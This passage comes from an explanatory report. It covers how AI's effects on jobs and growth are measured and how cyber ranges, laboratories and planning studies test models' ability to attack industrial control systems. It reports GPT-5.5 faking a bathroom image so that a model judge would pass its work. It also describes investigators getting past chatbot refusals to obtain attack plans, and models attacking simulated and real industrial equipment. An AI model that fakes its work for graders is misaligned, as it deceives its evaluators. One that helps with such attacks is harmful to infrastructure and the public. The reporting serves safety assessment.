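Language models write the questions for the rest. For each task, a model invents a worker with an employer, a job title and some years of experience. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then plays this worker in an interview and supplies a request that supposedly saved 90–100% of the time on the task. A stronger model checks whether somebody in the job would do such a thing and whether the request contains enough information to answer it. If the request fails on either point, GPT-5-mini tries again with a smaller claimed saving. Without this check, GPT-5-mini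 could invent an implausible request to justify a large saving.

Another language model scores each answer against one from a reference model, OpenAI's o3-mini, on a five-point scale from significantly worse to significantly better. Unlike GDPval, which compares models with professionals, EconEvals therefore compares them with an older model. The team has questions for every activity but has published scores for only 226 benchmarks: 143 activities with real questions, 40 activities with synthetic ones, and 43 occupations that also appear in GDPval.

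On those 43 occupations, EconEvals and GDPval scores have an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. In most cases, EconEvals predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks did, though not every correlation was statistically significant. The team estimates that its questions for these occupations cost under $1,000, while GDPval's cost more than $500,000, based on the wages of the people who reviewed the tasks. It has only low-to-medium confidence in the second figure, which leaves out the time spent writing the tasks.

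*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* acknowledges that GDPval has better data. GDPval tests whether an agent can deliver a finished legal brief, whereas EconEvals tests whether a chatbot can help with the legal research. The ten models with scores exclude some expensive ones and all the leading models of 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came first on 35 of the 37 activities with a clear winner, but this is little evidence of how it would compare with the models left out.

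Using a model as the judge adds another source of error. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on earlier models. But it passed newer models' work far too often, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products when people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. This suggests that EconEvals can be trusted more to rank models than to measure how good each one is.

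Human grading across many occupations is possible, though expensive. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. It found that model capabilities mostly improve continuously and across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. If so, a model's results on some occupations should be a fair guide to its results on others where the work is mainly text. EconEvals also suggests this, since models ranked similarly on activities that appear in public chats and on activities that don't.

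### Exposure

Economists use exposure to measure how much of a job a model could affect, which a quality score doesn't show. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks, or of its working time, that a technology could speed up or do. *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, first appeared in 2023 and popularised the measure for language models, according to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. In studies of this type, researchers list what models can do, then workers, experts or a language model rate how much time those abilities would save on each task. Other researchers infer exposure from what people already use AI for, which misses uses that nobody has tried yet.

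Ratings from a task list can be too high because nobody has to spell out how the task gets done. Wan and colleagues give the example of a restaurant host who takes reservations. A 2026 rubric updated from Eloundou and colleagues' work gives an estimated saving of 80–100%. Going through the steps lowers the estimate to 0–25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's booking system or telephone can't update the waiting list or call anyone back.

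EconEvals includes such a breakdown for every task. A language model plays a worker, lists the steps of the task and estimates the minutes for each. It then reads a sample request with a chatbot's answer and estimates how many minutes that kind of help would save. The team runs this three times and takes the median. For computer programmers, one O*NET task is to write, analyse, review and rewrite programs. The simulated programmer is working on software that matches payment records:

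| Step | Minutes | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the requirements with the product manager | 30 | 10 |
| Review the existing code and documentation | 45 | 10 |
| Design the workflow diagram | 60 | 25 |
| Define the data models and interfaces | 40 | 17 |
| Write the core algorithm in outline | 45 | 25 |
| Split the work into subtasks and estimate the effort | 20 | 10 |
| Go through the design with colleagues | 25 | 8 |
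| Revise and publish the design | 25 | 10 |

The steps add up to 290 minutes, of which the chatbot saves 115, or 40%. EconEvals discards steps that belong to other tasks, so its total may differ. But any combination of two or more of these steps gives a saving above 25%, the threshold at which EconEvals counts a task as at least moderately exposed. The simulation does the same calculation for the programmer's other tasks, and the occupation counts toward the headline figure if at least half of the tasks reach the threshold.

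By this measure, 47% of the 857 occupations in the comparison are exposed, compared with 69% by the rubric. Jobs that rely heavily on reading and writing tend to have the most exposed tasks. Physical work is the most common obstacle to larger savings, but real-time monitoring, live conversation, privacy rules and proprietary systems also limit savings on many tasks. An agent with a login could get past some of these obstacles, so exposure could rise quickly in places where chatbots are of little use today, including control rooms.

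### What exposure leaves open

The 47% headline figure is the share of occupations that qualify, regardless of how many people work in them, so it doesn't mean that AI can do 47% of jobs. An occupation can also qualify with a small time saving. For example, if all its tasks take equal time, and AI saves 25% of the time on half of them and none on the rest, the worker saves only an eighth of the working day.

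*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* states that exposure does not guarantee higher productivity or job losses. As with the building firm's bookkeeper, the outcome depends on how the employer uses the 115 minutes the programmer saves, and the exposure figure is the same whatever the employer chooses.

Few people may be getting these time savings. The team compared its estimates with Anthropic's published data on Claude use and found that people used Claude little or not at all for 5,681 of the 7,159 exposed tasks, or 79%. Some of this gap must be unused potential, but the comparison probably overstates how much. People may use another company's model for the same tasks. The comparison also counts a task as little used if it accounts for less than 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude's website and app. If that traffic were spread evenly over all O*NET tasks, each would get only about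 twice that share, so a task in a small occupation could fall below the threshold even if everyone who does it used Claude.

The simulation also predicted little time saved on 539 tasks with noticeable Claude use. Either people use Claude on these tasks even though it saves them little time, or the simulation underestimated the saving. Timing real workers on a sample of tasks would help settle this. The team has compared its estimates with usage data and the older rubric, but language models produced the numbers for both the simulation and the rubric.

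The simulated workers may overestimate the minutes they would save, which would make the estimates too high, while the limitation to chatbots makes the estimates too low for a firm that uses agents. The second error grows as agents improve, so 47% is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of what AI could speed up in late 2026.

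## How do assessors get from task ability to jobs and growth?

Exposure estimates show which tasks AI could speed up, but not whether people use it for those tasks or what employers do with the time saved. AI companies' usage records help answer the first question, and employment statistics help answer the second. Both describe only the past, so forecasts of growth also need a model of the economy.

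### What people use Claude for

Anthropic publishes statistics on the use of its models as the Anthropic Economic Index. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about every conversation in a sample, and Anthropic uses the answers to measure the complexity of the task, the skill involved, the purpose (work, education or personal), how much Claude decided on its own, and whether it succeeded. The Index also matches conversations to O*NET tasks, and uses those tasks to link them to occupations.

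Another label separates automation from augmentation. In automation, the user hands over the whole task, as in "translate this document", or only asks for corrections in a loop. In augmentation, the user and Claude work on the task together. The trade publication PPC Land reports that augmentation rose from 52% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026. The split depends heavily on definitions. Automation fell sharply among customers who build Claude into their own software, and PPC Land attributes this to a shift in how workflows are classified.

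Neither label shows what happens to a job, since even somebody who works alongside Claude might take over a colleague's work.

In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a label for what each conversation produces. In chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, 93% of conversations had an identifiable product. The most common were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Much of this isn't paid work, since about 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

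The June edition also shows how much the product affects the way people work. The median conversation that produced a blog post in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. The same task can therefore count as augmentation in one product and automation in another.

Anthropic linked usage to a survey for the first time, with about 9,700 respondents. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, and 38% of those gave AI as a reason. The 10% figure is slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the US. Respondents worried more about others, with over a third putting a junior colleague's chance of job loss above 60%.

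These respondents are far from typical workers. About 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% are women. The survey also showed that an assessor who inferred people's jobs from the requests in usage records would miss most of the managers. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things.

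The records also contain little data on most kinds of work. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in the January edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* that ten tasks accounted for 24% of conversations. Anthropic withholds figures for tasks with very little use, and *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* calculates that the January data cover only 17.2% of O*NET tasks.

The main limitation of Anthropic's data is that it covers only Anthropic's own customers, and more data from Anthropic would not fix that. If a law firm switches from Claude to a rival, Claude's figures fall even though the firm works exactly as before. The records also end with the conversation, so they can show that Claude drafted a contract, but not whether anyone signed it or whether the firm then hired one fewer lawyer.

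The US Census Bureau avoids depending on one supplier by asking firms directly. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey reported using AI, according to the research group Employ America. The share was 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The Bureau asked the same question on the last two dates, so a change in wording doesn't explain the rise of four percentage points between them. But the survey counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that runs its accounts on AI agents, so it shows how widely firms have adopted AI but little about how much work it does for them.

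### The gap among young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) look for early effects of AI on employment using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the US. They follow a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

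Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace, it would stand at 110% of its 2022 level instead of 89%:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%, and in the most exposed group by about 4%. A large change among young workers can have little effect on such totals because they made up only 7.4% of the sample in 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the results monthly.

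The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs left or lost them less often than before. Base pay hardly diverged, but the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also combined the payrolls with the Anthropic Economic Index. Young people's employment did worse in jobs where Claude users mostly automate, with growth about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation. Augmentation had no clear link with young people's employment, and for workers over 40 it went with slightly faster growth. This is the study's best evidence that AI plays a part, because a general slump in office jobs would not obviously be worse in the jobs where people use Claude to automate.

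Some managers also report hiring less because of AI. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes interviews that Anthropic's economists held at 58 of the company's US business customers. Only two said that AI had eliminated a role and cost someone a job, but about two thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Ten had hired more because of AI, mainly to install and support it. These comparisons rely on managers' guesses about what would have happened without AI, and Anthropic's customers are not a random sample of firms. But payroll data show the same pattern of fewer hires and few dismissals.

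### Other explanations for the gap

Education is the most serious rival explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment has done 18 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9 points, which is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8 points, which is not significant even at that level.

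The adjustment behind the smaller figure may rightly remove an effect unrelated to AI, if graduates had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted teaching in the pandemic. But it may also remove part of AI's own effect, if AI is best at replacing what people learn from textbooks. The data can't easily settle this because there are hardly any unexposed graduate jobs to compare with. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

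The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause. David Deming, a Harvard economist, says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects remote work. OPB also cites a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers.

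The payroll data also show an earlier decline. The most exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, and their lead over the least exposed shrank from mid-2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the lead was back to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so a return to normal should have ended then, but the exposed jobs lost about another 17 points. In an earlier version of the study, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of controls, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier declines mainly to causes other than AI. That fits the Census figures. Under 4% of firms used AI in September 2023, so it seems unlikely that it had already changed national hiring much.

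Lambert and Schindler (2026) find that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed this method as closely as they could on the ADP payrolls and still found that exposure predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, and define "junior" by role instead of age. Young people have also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may explain some of it.

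Unemployment figures seem to contradict the study more directly, but they are stronger evidence against mass job loss than against a fall in entry-level hiring. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over the last three years for young people both with and without degrees. Because graduates work in more exposed jobs, it concludes that AI is probably not the cause. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment has risen no faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. These figures can miss a fall in entry-level hiring because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop counts as employed. A graduate who finds no work has no previous occupation to record, so she is left out of the unemployment rates for individual occupations.

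A bigger reason for caution is that the result may not hold outside the sample. ADP's clients in the study are larger than the average US firm, and all of them survived the whole period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results for 2022 to 2024 with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The employment gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the payrolls but 2.2 in the survey, where the margin of error includes zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary, attributes the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions of the survey's weights. A finance ministry would be unwise to estimate the jobs lost to AI by multiplying 19% by the number of young people in exposed jobs.

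### Deriving a growth forecast

Economists and AI executives disagree widely about how much AI will increase growth. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* contrasts two predictions. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in 2024 that AI would add roughly 0.9–1.6% to GDP over a decade, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts that AI could enable growth of 10–20% a year.

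Acemoglu's forecast starts from a simple formula for productivity, the amount an economy produces from given labour and capital:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He estimated that AI would affect tasks making up about 4.6% of production costs and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. If a mix of goods and services costs $100 to produce, the affected tasks account for $4.60, and AI saves 14.4% of that, or 66 cents. The same output then costs $99.34, so productivity rises by about 0.66% over ten years. His figures for GDP are higher because more productive firms also invest more. His 4.6% share is much lower than most exposure estimates because he counts only tasks that firms would find worth automating within the decade.

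The formula works for small changes, but for large ones simple multiplication gives too low an answer. If AI halved the cost of everything, the same resources would produce twice as much, a gain of 100% and not 50%. As long as the economy needs the same mix of tasks for each unit of output, the exact version is

gain = 1 ÷ (1 − share × saving) − 1

Changing one of Acemoglu's inputs at a time gives:

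| Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 4.6% | 50% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 4.6% | 100% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 14.4% | 16.8% | 1.6% |

Raising only one of the two inputs would not produce Amodei's forecast. Even if AI did the 4.6% of tasks at no cost, or cut the cost of every task in the economy by 14.4%, annual growth would rise by less than two percentage points.

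Growth of 10% a year multiplies output by 2.6 in a decade. For cost savings alone to achieve this, the share of tasks AI takes on, multiplied by the average saving on those tasks, has to reach 61%. AI could get there by doing 77% of all tasks, including physical ones, at a fifth of their present cost. Growth of 20% a year multiplies output by 6.2 in a decade and requires the same product to reach 84%. Ordinary growth and extra investment would supply some of the increase, so the actual requirements are somewhat lower, but the forecast still assumes far more than better office chatbots.

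Both of Acemoglu's inputs predate coding agents and are probably too low for the models of late 2026, but assessors should choose replacements carefully. In the GitHub study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI increased code changes far more than software releases, so a saving calculated from code changes would be much too large.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the savings from doing more cheaply the tasks that people already do, so it leaves out new tasks. One example from Anthropic's interviews is a dental office where an AI agent now answers late-night calls that used to go to voicemail. The formula misses this service because there was no earlier cost to cut.

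Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* presents a model of the US economy in 2030. It treats each job as a bundle of tasks. AI can leave each task alone, augment it or automate it, and can also add new tasks to the job. Users enter their own expectations of how capable AI will be and how widely firms will use it. In scenarios where the economy grows at up to about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise, depending on the industry. In scenarios with faster growth than any on record, society becomes far richer, but wages and job prospects for knowledge workers get worse. The model shows what follows from a user's assumptions, so its fastest scenarios are not evidence that such growth is likely.

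Automated research could matter even more. Acemoglu's formula gives a one-time rise in productivity, after which growth returns to its old rate. Research changes the growth rate itself, because each discovery makes further production cheaper. If AI scientists raised productivity growth from 1% to 3% a year, productivity after ten years would be about 22% higher than without them, more than 30 times Acemoglu's 0.66%. Sustained growth of 10–20% is much easier to imagine from automated research than from savings on existing tasks.

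The main disagreement is over whether AI can speed up research that much. People still have to run clinical trials, build factories and get permission to connect them to the grid. If these steps take as long as before, a tenfold increase in ideas might add little to growth for years, just as extra code waited for reviewers at the software company. Optimists have to explain how AI will speed up these steps too, and pessimists have to explain why the steps would stay slow when there was so much more to gain from speeding them up.

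### Attributing an effect to one model

Everything so far concerns AI in general, but a safety evaluation usually concerns one model. Competitors may offer something nearly as good within weeks of that model's release, which makes its own effect hard to define, let alone measure.

A firm might produce 100 units a week without AI, 110 with either of two similar models, and 111 with both. Removing one model would then reduce output by one unit, while removing both would reduce it by 11. If each developer reports only the effect of removing its own model, the two reports add up to two units and leave out the other nine. An assessor could credit each developer with half of the 11 units, but that wouldn't predict what would happen if one developer held back its release.

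A more useful measure is how much sooner a model's release brought its gains and harms. If rivals would have matched the model six weeks later, the difference is six weeks. That hardly matters for jobs, but it may matter a lot for an attack on a water utility, because the utility could have used the time to patch its software. The estimate is wrong if the release itself made the rivals hurry.

Records of ordinary use rarely isolate the effect of one model. The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) sampled use from 5 to 12 February, three months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and during the week Opus 4.6 was released. A change in use since the previous sample, from November, could be due to either model, to users becoming more experienced, or to new kinds of customers.

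Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't does not easily isolate AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that adopters differ from other firms to begin with, that measures of adoption are poor, and that firms may change their hiring in anticipation. One firm's adoption can also affect firms that don't adopt. If a builder with AI wins contracts from one without it, the comparison counts the same contracts twice, as a gain for the first and a loss for the second, even though no more houses are built.

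A developer could do much better by staggering access at random. It would give a new model to half of its business customers, chosen by lot, and to the rest six weeks later. Both halves could use rival products throughout, so the difference between them would measure what this model adds to a market that already has substitutes. Some firms with early access wouldn't use it, which the assessor can correct for:

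effect on users = difference in output ÷ difference in the share using the model

If firms with early access process 3% more invoices than other firms, and 60% of them use the model while none of the others can, the effect on the users is 3% ÷ 0.6, or 5%. Some of this gain may be contracts that merely moved from one firm to another. The developer could address this by randomly assigning early access to whole towns or trades instead of single firms.

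Something close to this happened at Anthropic, where engineers took up coding agents at different times. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the same employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, in the Financial Express, reports that the study compared 192 engineers who adopted the agents during the period studied with 74 who did not, and that code output increased sharply after adoption. But adoption was not randomly assigned, so keener or busier engineers may have started first. The result also concerns coding agents as a group, at a company that sells them.

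The same study shows why an assessor shouldn't rely on simple trends. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer at Anthropic grew about 5.1 times, while invoices processed per employee in accounts payable grew 1.4 times. Over a longer period, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Anthropic was also expanding quickly, and a growing company may want experienced staff and process more invoices with or without AI. But around a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI, which makes some effect on hiring plausible.

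Outages also provide evidence, because nobody chooses when a model fails without warning. An assessor can therefore compare firms that depend on the model with firms that use a competitor. The comparison has to include the following days, because staff may catch up when the model returns. A longer interruption, such as the US government's restriction of access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026, would also show how many users switch to another model and how much they lose by switching. For a utility that schedules its pumps with a model, the output lost during an outage also measures how well the staff cope without it.

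None of these designs can measure one model's effect on jobs. Firms take months or years to change whom they hire, but an outage ends in hours and a staggered release ends when the second group gets access. Extending the delay to two years would give a better estimate of the effect on employment, but by then both groups would be using newer models. An assessor can therefore hope to measure one release's effect on invoices or code, but has to estimate the effect on jobs for a whole generation of models together.

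## How is the threat to industrial control systems tested?

To study the threat without waiting for blackouts, testers let AI models attack copies of the systems they are worried about, or ask the models to plan an attack. Most of the copies imitate office networks, although one recent test used real industrial equipment. The attack on the Monterrey water utility can be used to check how well the test results hold outside the laboratory.

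### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated network in which testers can try attacks without touching real systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has experts build its ranges from computers, services and deliberate weaknesses, arranged so that each step of an attack makes the next one possible. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in.

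One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, represents a company network, and the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model works as an agent with ordinary security-testing software. It enters a command, reads the output and decides what to try next, until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget of up to 100 million tokens.

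Testers record how many steps the model completed as well as whether it finished, because otherwise all the models that fail would look the same. As with other benchmarks, a token limit can make the score too low. AISI found that models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

The Last Ones has no defenders, and the model loses nothing by setting off alarms. This makes the range much easier than it may sound, because the model can retry a failed step for free. Suppose that a model succeeds at any step 95% of the time, and that its attempts are independent of one another. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is then

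chance of finishing = (chance of passing one step)³²

| Conditions | Chance of passing one step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| One try at each step | 95% | 19% |
| A second try if the first fails | 99.75% | 92% |
| A second try, but defenders end half of the attacks that fail a first try | 97.4% | 43% |

The numbers are invented, and the steps of a real attack depend on one another. But the example shows how a model could do very well on an undefended range and much worse against staff who notice its mistakes.

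### AISI's results

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI also has a range called Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No model completed it until AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May:

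| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the earlier version was an internal checkpoint and that the organisations with access received a much stronger version. AISI's first results therefore probably understated what those organisations could do with the model.

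In early attempts at Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck on the office-IT part of the attack, and so did GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Neither got far enough to show what it could do to the control system, so these failures are weak evidence about industrial skills. The newer checkpoint's three completions are better evidence, but they come from a small simulation with no defenders.

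AISI has since made its office ranges harder. In December 2026, it reported on Zero Energy, a simulated research company with endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on each computer), encrypted or signed internal traffic and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

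Zero Energy still had no security team to respond to alerts. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, some Windows protections were also off, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

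The low cost is arguably as important as the success rate. At $168 a run, an attacker could target a hundred organisations for under $17,000 and would need only a few of them to be badly defended.

### Why an office network is a poor stand-in for a plant

Unlike a thief who only has to copy a company's database, an intruder in a water plant who wants to cut off the supply has to work out which equipment matters, what it is doing at that moment and what will happen if it stops. Switching off one pump may achieve nothing if the storage tank is full or a second pump starts automatically. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), which covers a review of recent attacks by the security company Kaspersky, identifies the need for this kind of knowledge as the main obstacle for attackers. Kaspersky expects the obstacle to shrink because industrial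 firms are putting their own engineering problems to public AI models, and it thinks attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that accumulates there.

In some ways, a plant is an easier target than an office. Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, and much of it has weak login checks or none. Operators also delay software updates because installing them can require shutting down the plant. A model that fails against a hardened office network might therefore do well against an old pumping station, if it can reach the control system.

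Scoring attacks by completed steps can also understate the threat. A failed attack on a test range scores low and does no harm, but real industrial systems can react badly to unexpected network traffic. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* points out that even a failed attack can halt operations. An incompetent attacker with a capable model might stop pumps by accident.

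Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer FKIE institute tried to include the physical behaviour of the grid in PowerRange, a simulator for training electricity grid staff. pv magazine's *New simulation platform lets energy operators train against realistic cyberattacks* (2026) reports that such a range has to model control centres, field devices and physical processes as well as office computers. The training body SANS went further in Locked Shields, NATO's annual cyber exercise, where 16 teams defended nearly 70 physical control devices. SANS staff explain in Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* that a team's mistakes slow down turbines and open circuit breakers. These exercises test people, but using a frontier model as the attacker in one would supply much of the evidence that AISI's ranges lack.

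### A laboratory with real controllers

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm, published a test on real equipment in October 2026. Its isolated laboratory in Virginia represents a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including controllers, a motor drive, a robotic arm and a SCADA platform, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the firm used two models from leading developers, which it didn't name. Its staff gave the models the boundaries of the network and some general directions, but no technical documents or source code.

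The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to acting inside the zone that controls production. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* also describes a test in which a model tried to change what the control room's screens displayed. Its first attempt had no effect, so it looked for the reason, corrected its approach and succeeded. The model also found a single server connected to 14 industrial devices, including every controller it had identified. An intruder on that server might be able to disturb a process while the operators' screens show it running normally.

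The models had to stop for human approval before exploiting a weakness or moving anything physical, so the test is poor evidence that a model could do the whole job alone. This limitation matters less for deliberate attacks, because a human attacker could also approve each action.

Firewalls, separation between parts of the network and endpoint protection slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often got round such obstacles by switching methods, but the delays could give anyone monitoring the system time to respond. Booz Allen's results don't show how an alert control-room team would have used that time.

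Eight out of eight is also a count of objectives, so it doesn't mean a success rate of 100%. Booz Allen describes the findings as preliminary, and its claim about expertise would be stronger with a comparison group, such as engineers attempting the same objectives without a model. The firm also has a commercial interest, since its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* offers industrial operators protection against the kind of attack that it tested. That doesn't make the results false, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

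### Testing plans instead of attacks

Planning tests are cheaper because they need no equipment. Frenos, another company that sells industrial security, gave ten unnamed models information about simulated water, power and other industrial systems, and assessed how the models would attack them. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides Frenos's 16,980 tests into 13,884 single decisions (82%), 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

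The three best models, all commercial, produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Yeniçağ reports full success rates of 17.9% to 31.9% for the same three. If both rates refer to the same attempts, about a fifth to a third of the workable plans fully succeeded. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have. Frenos itself says the study does not show that AI can choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction.

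Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, scored much lower. The best foreign one reached 36.2% and the best US one 5.2%. This is reassuring for now, because no developer can withdraw an open-weight model or block a user who misuses it. But AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months in cyber skills, a lag that can produce a large gap in scores when models improve this fast. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

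In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about attacking the electrical grid and the other two to a scenario about a bomb. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, all four refused at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards. Each chatbot supplied usable information within 12 hours. The GAO published its findings in November.

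The GAO had experts check what they could of the plans, and FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the experts expected the grid attack to have an impact. Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that the grid plans "had some hiccups" (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). Both grid plans involved physical attacks on substations, so they are evidence about a threat to critical infrastructure but not about a model's ability to interfere with industrial controls.

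Anthropic objected that the GAO had no baseline and so could not tell how much the chatbots added. The objection is strong, particularly since MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. The GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to draw statistical conclusions or compare the chatbots. Its test does show that the safeguards on four popular products could fail against determined users that spring. All four companies say they have since improved their products. OpenAI judged that three responses had broken its policies, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra refused the requests that had produced them.

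Producing a plan is weaker evidence than carrying one out because a reviewer may not know about obstacles that would stop an attacker, such as a changed password or a manual override on a pump. Planning tests can also underestimate a model, since an agent that can act may discover its mistakes and fix them, as the one in Booz Allen's laboratory did with the control-room screens. A 90% rate of workable plans is therefore a poor guide to the rate of successful attacks, which could be higher or lower.

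### What happened in Monterrey

The attack on the Monterrey water utility was part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organisations from December 2025 to February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the intruder's materials, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of the items, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The intruder used Claude for most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line script, and used OpenAI's models to process the stolen data.

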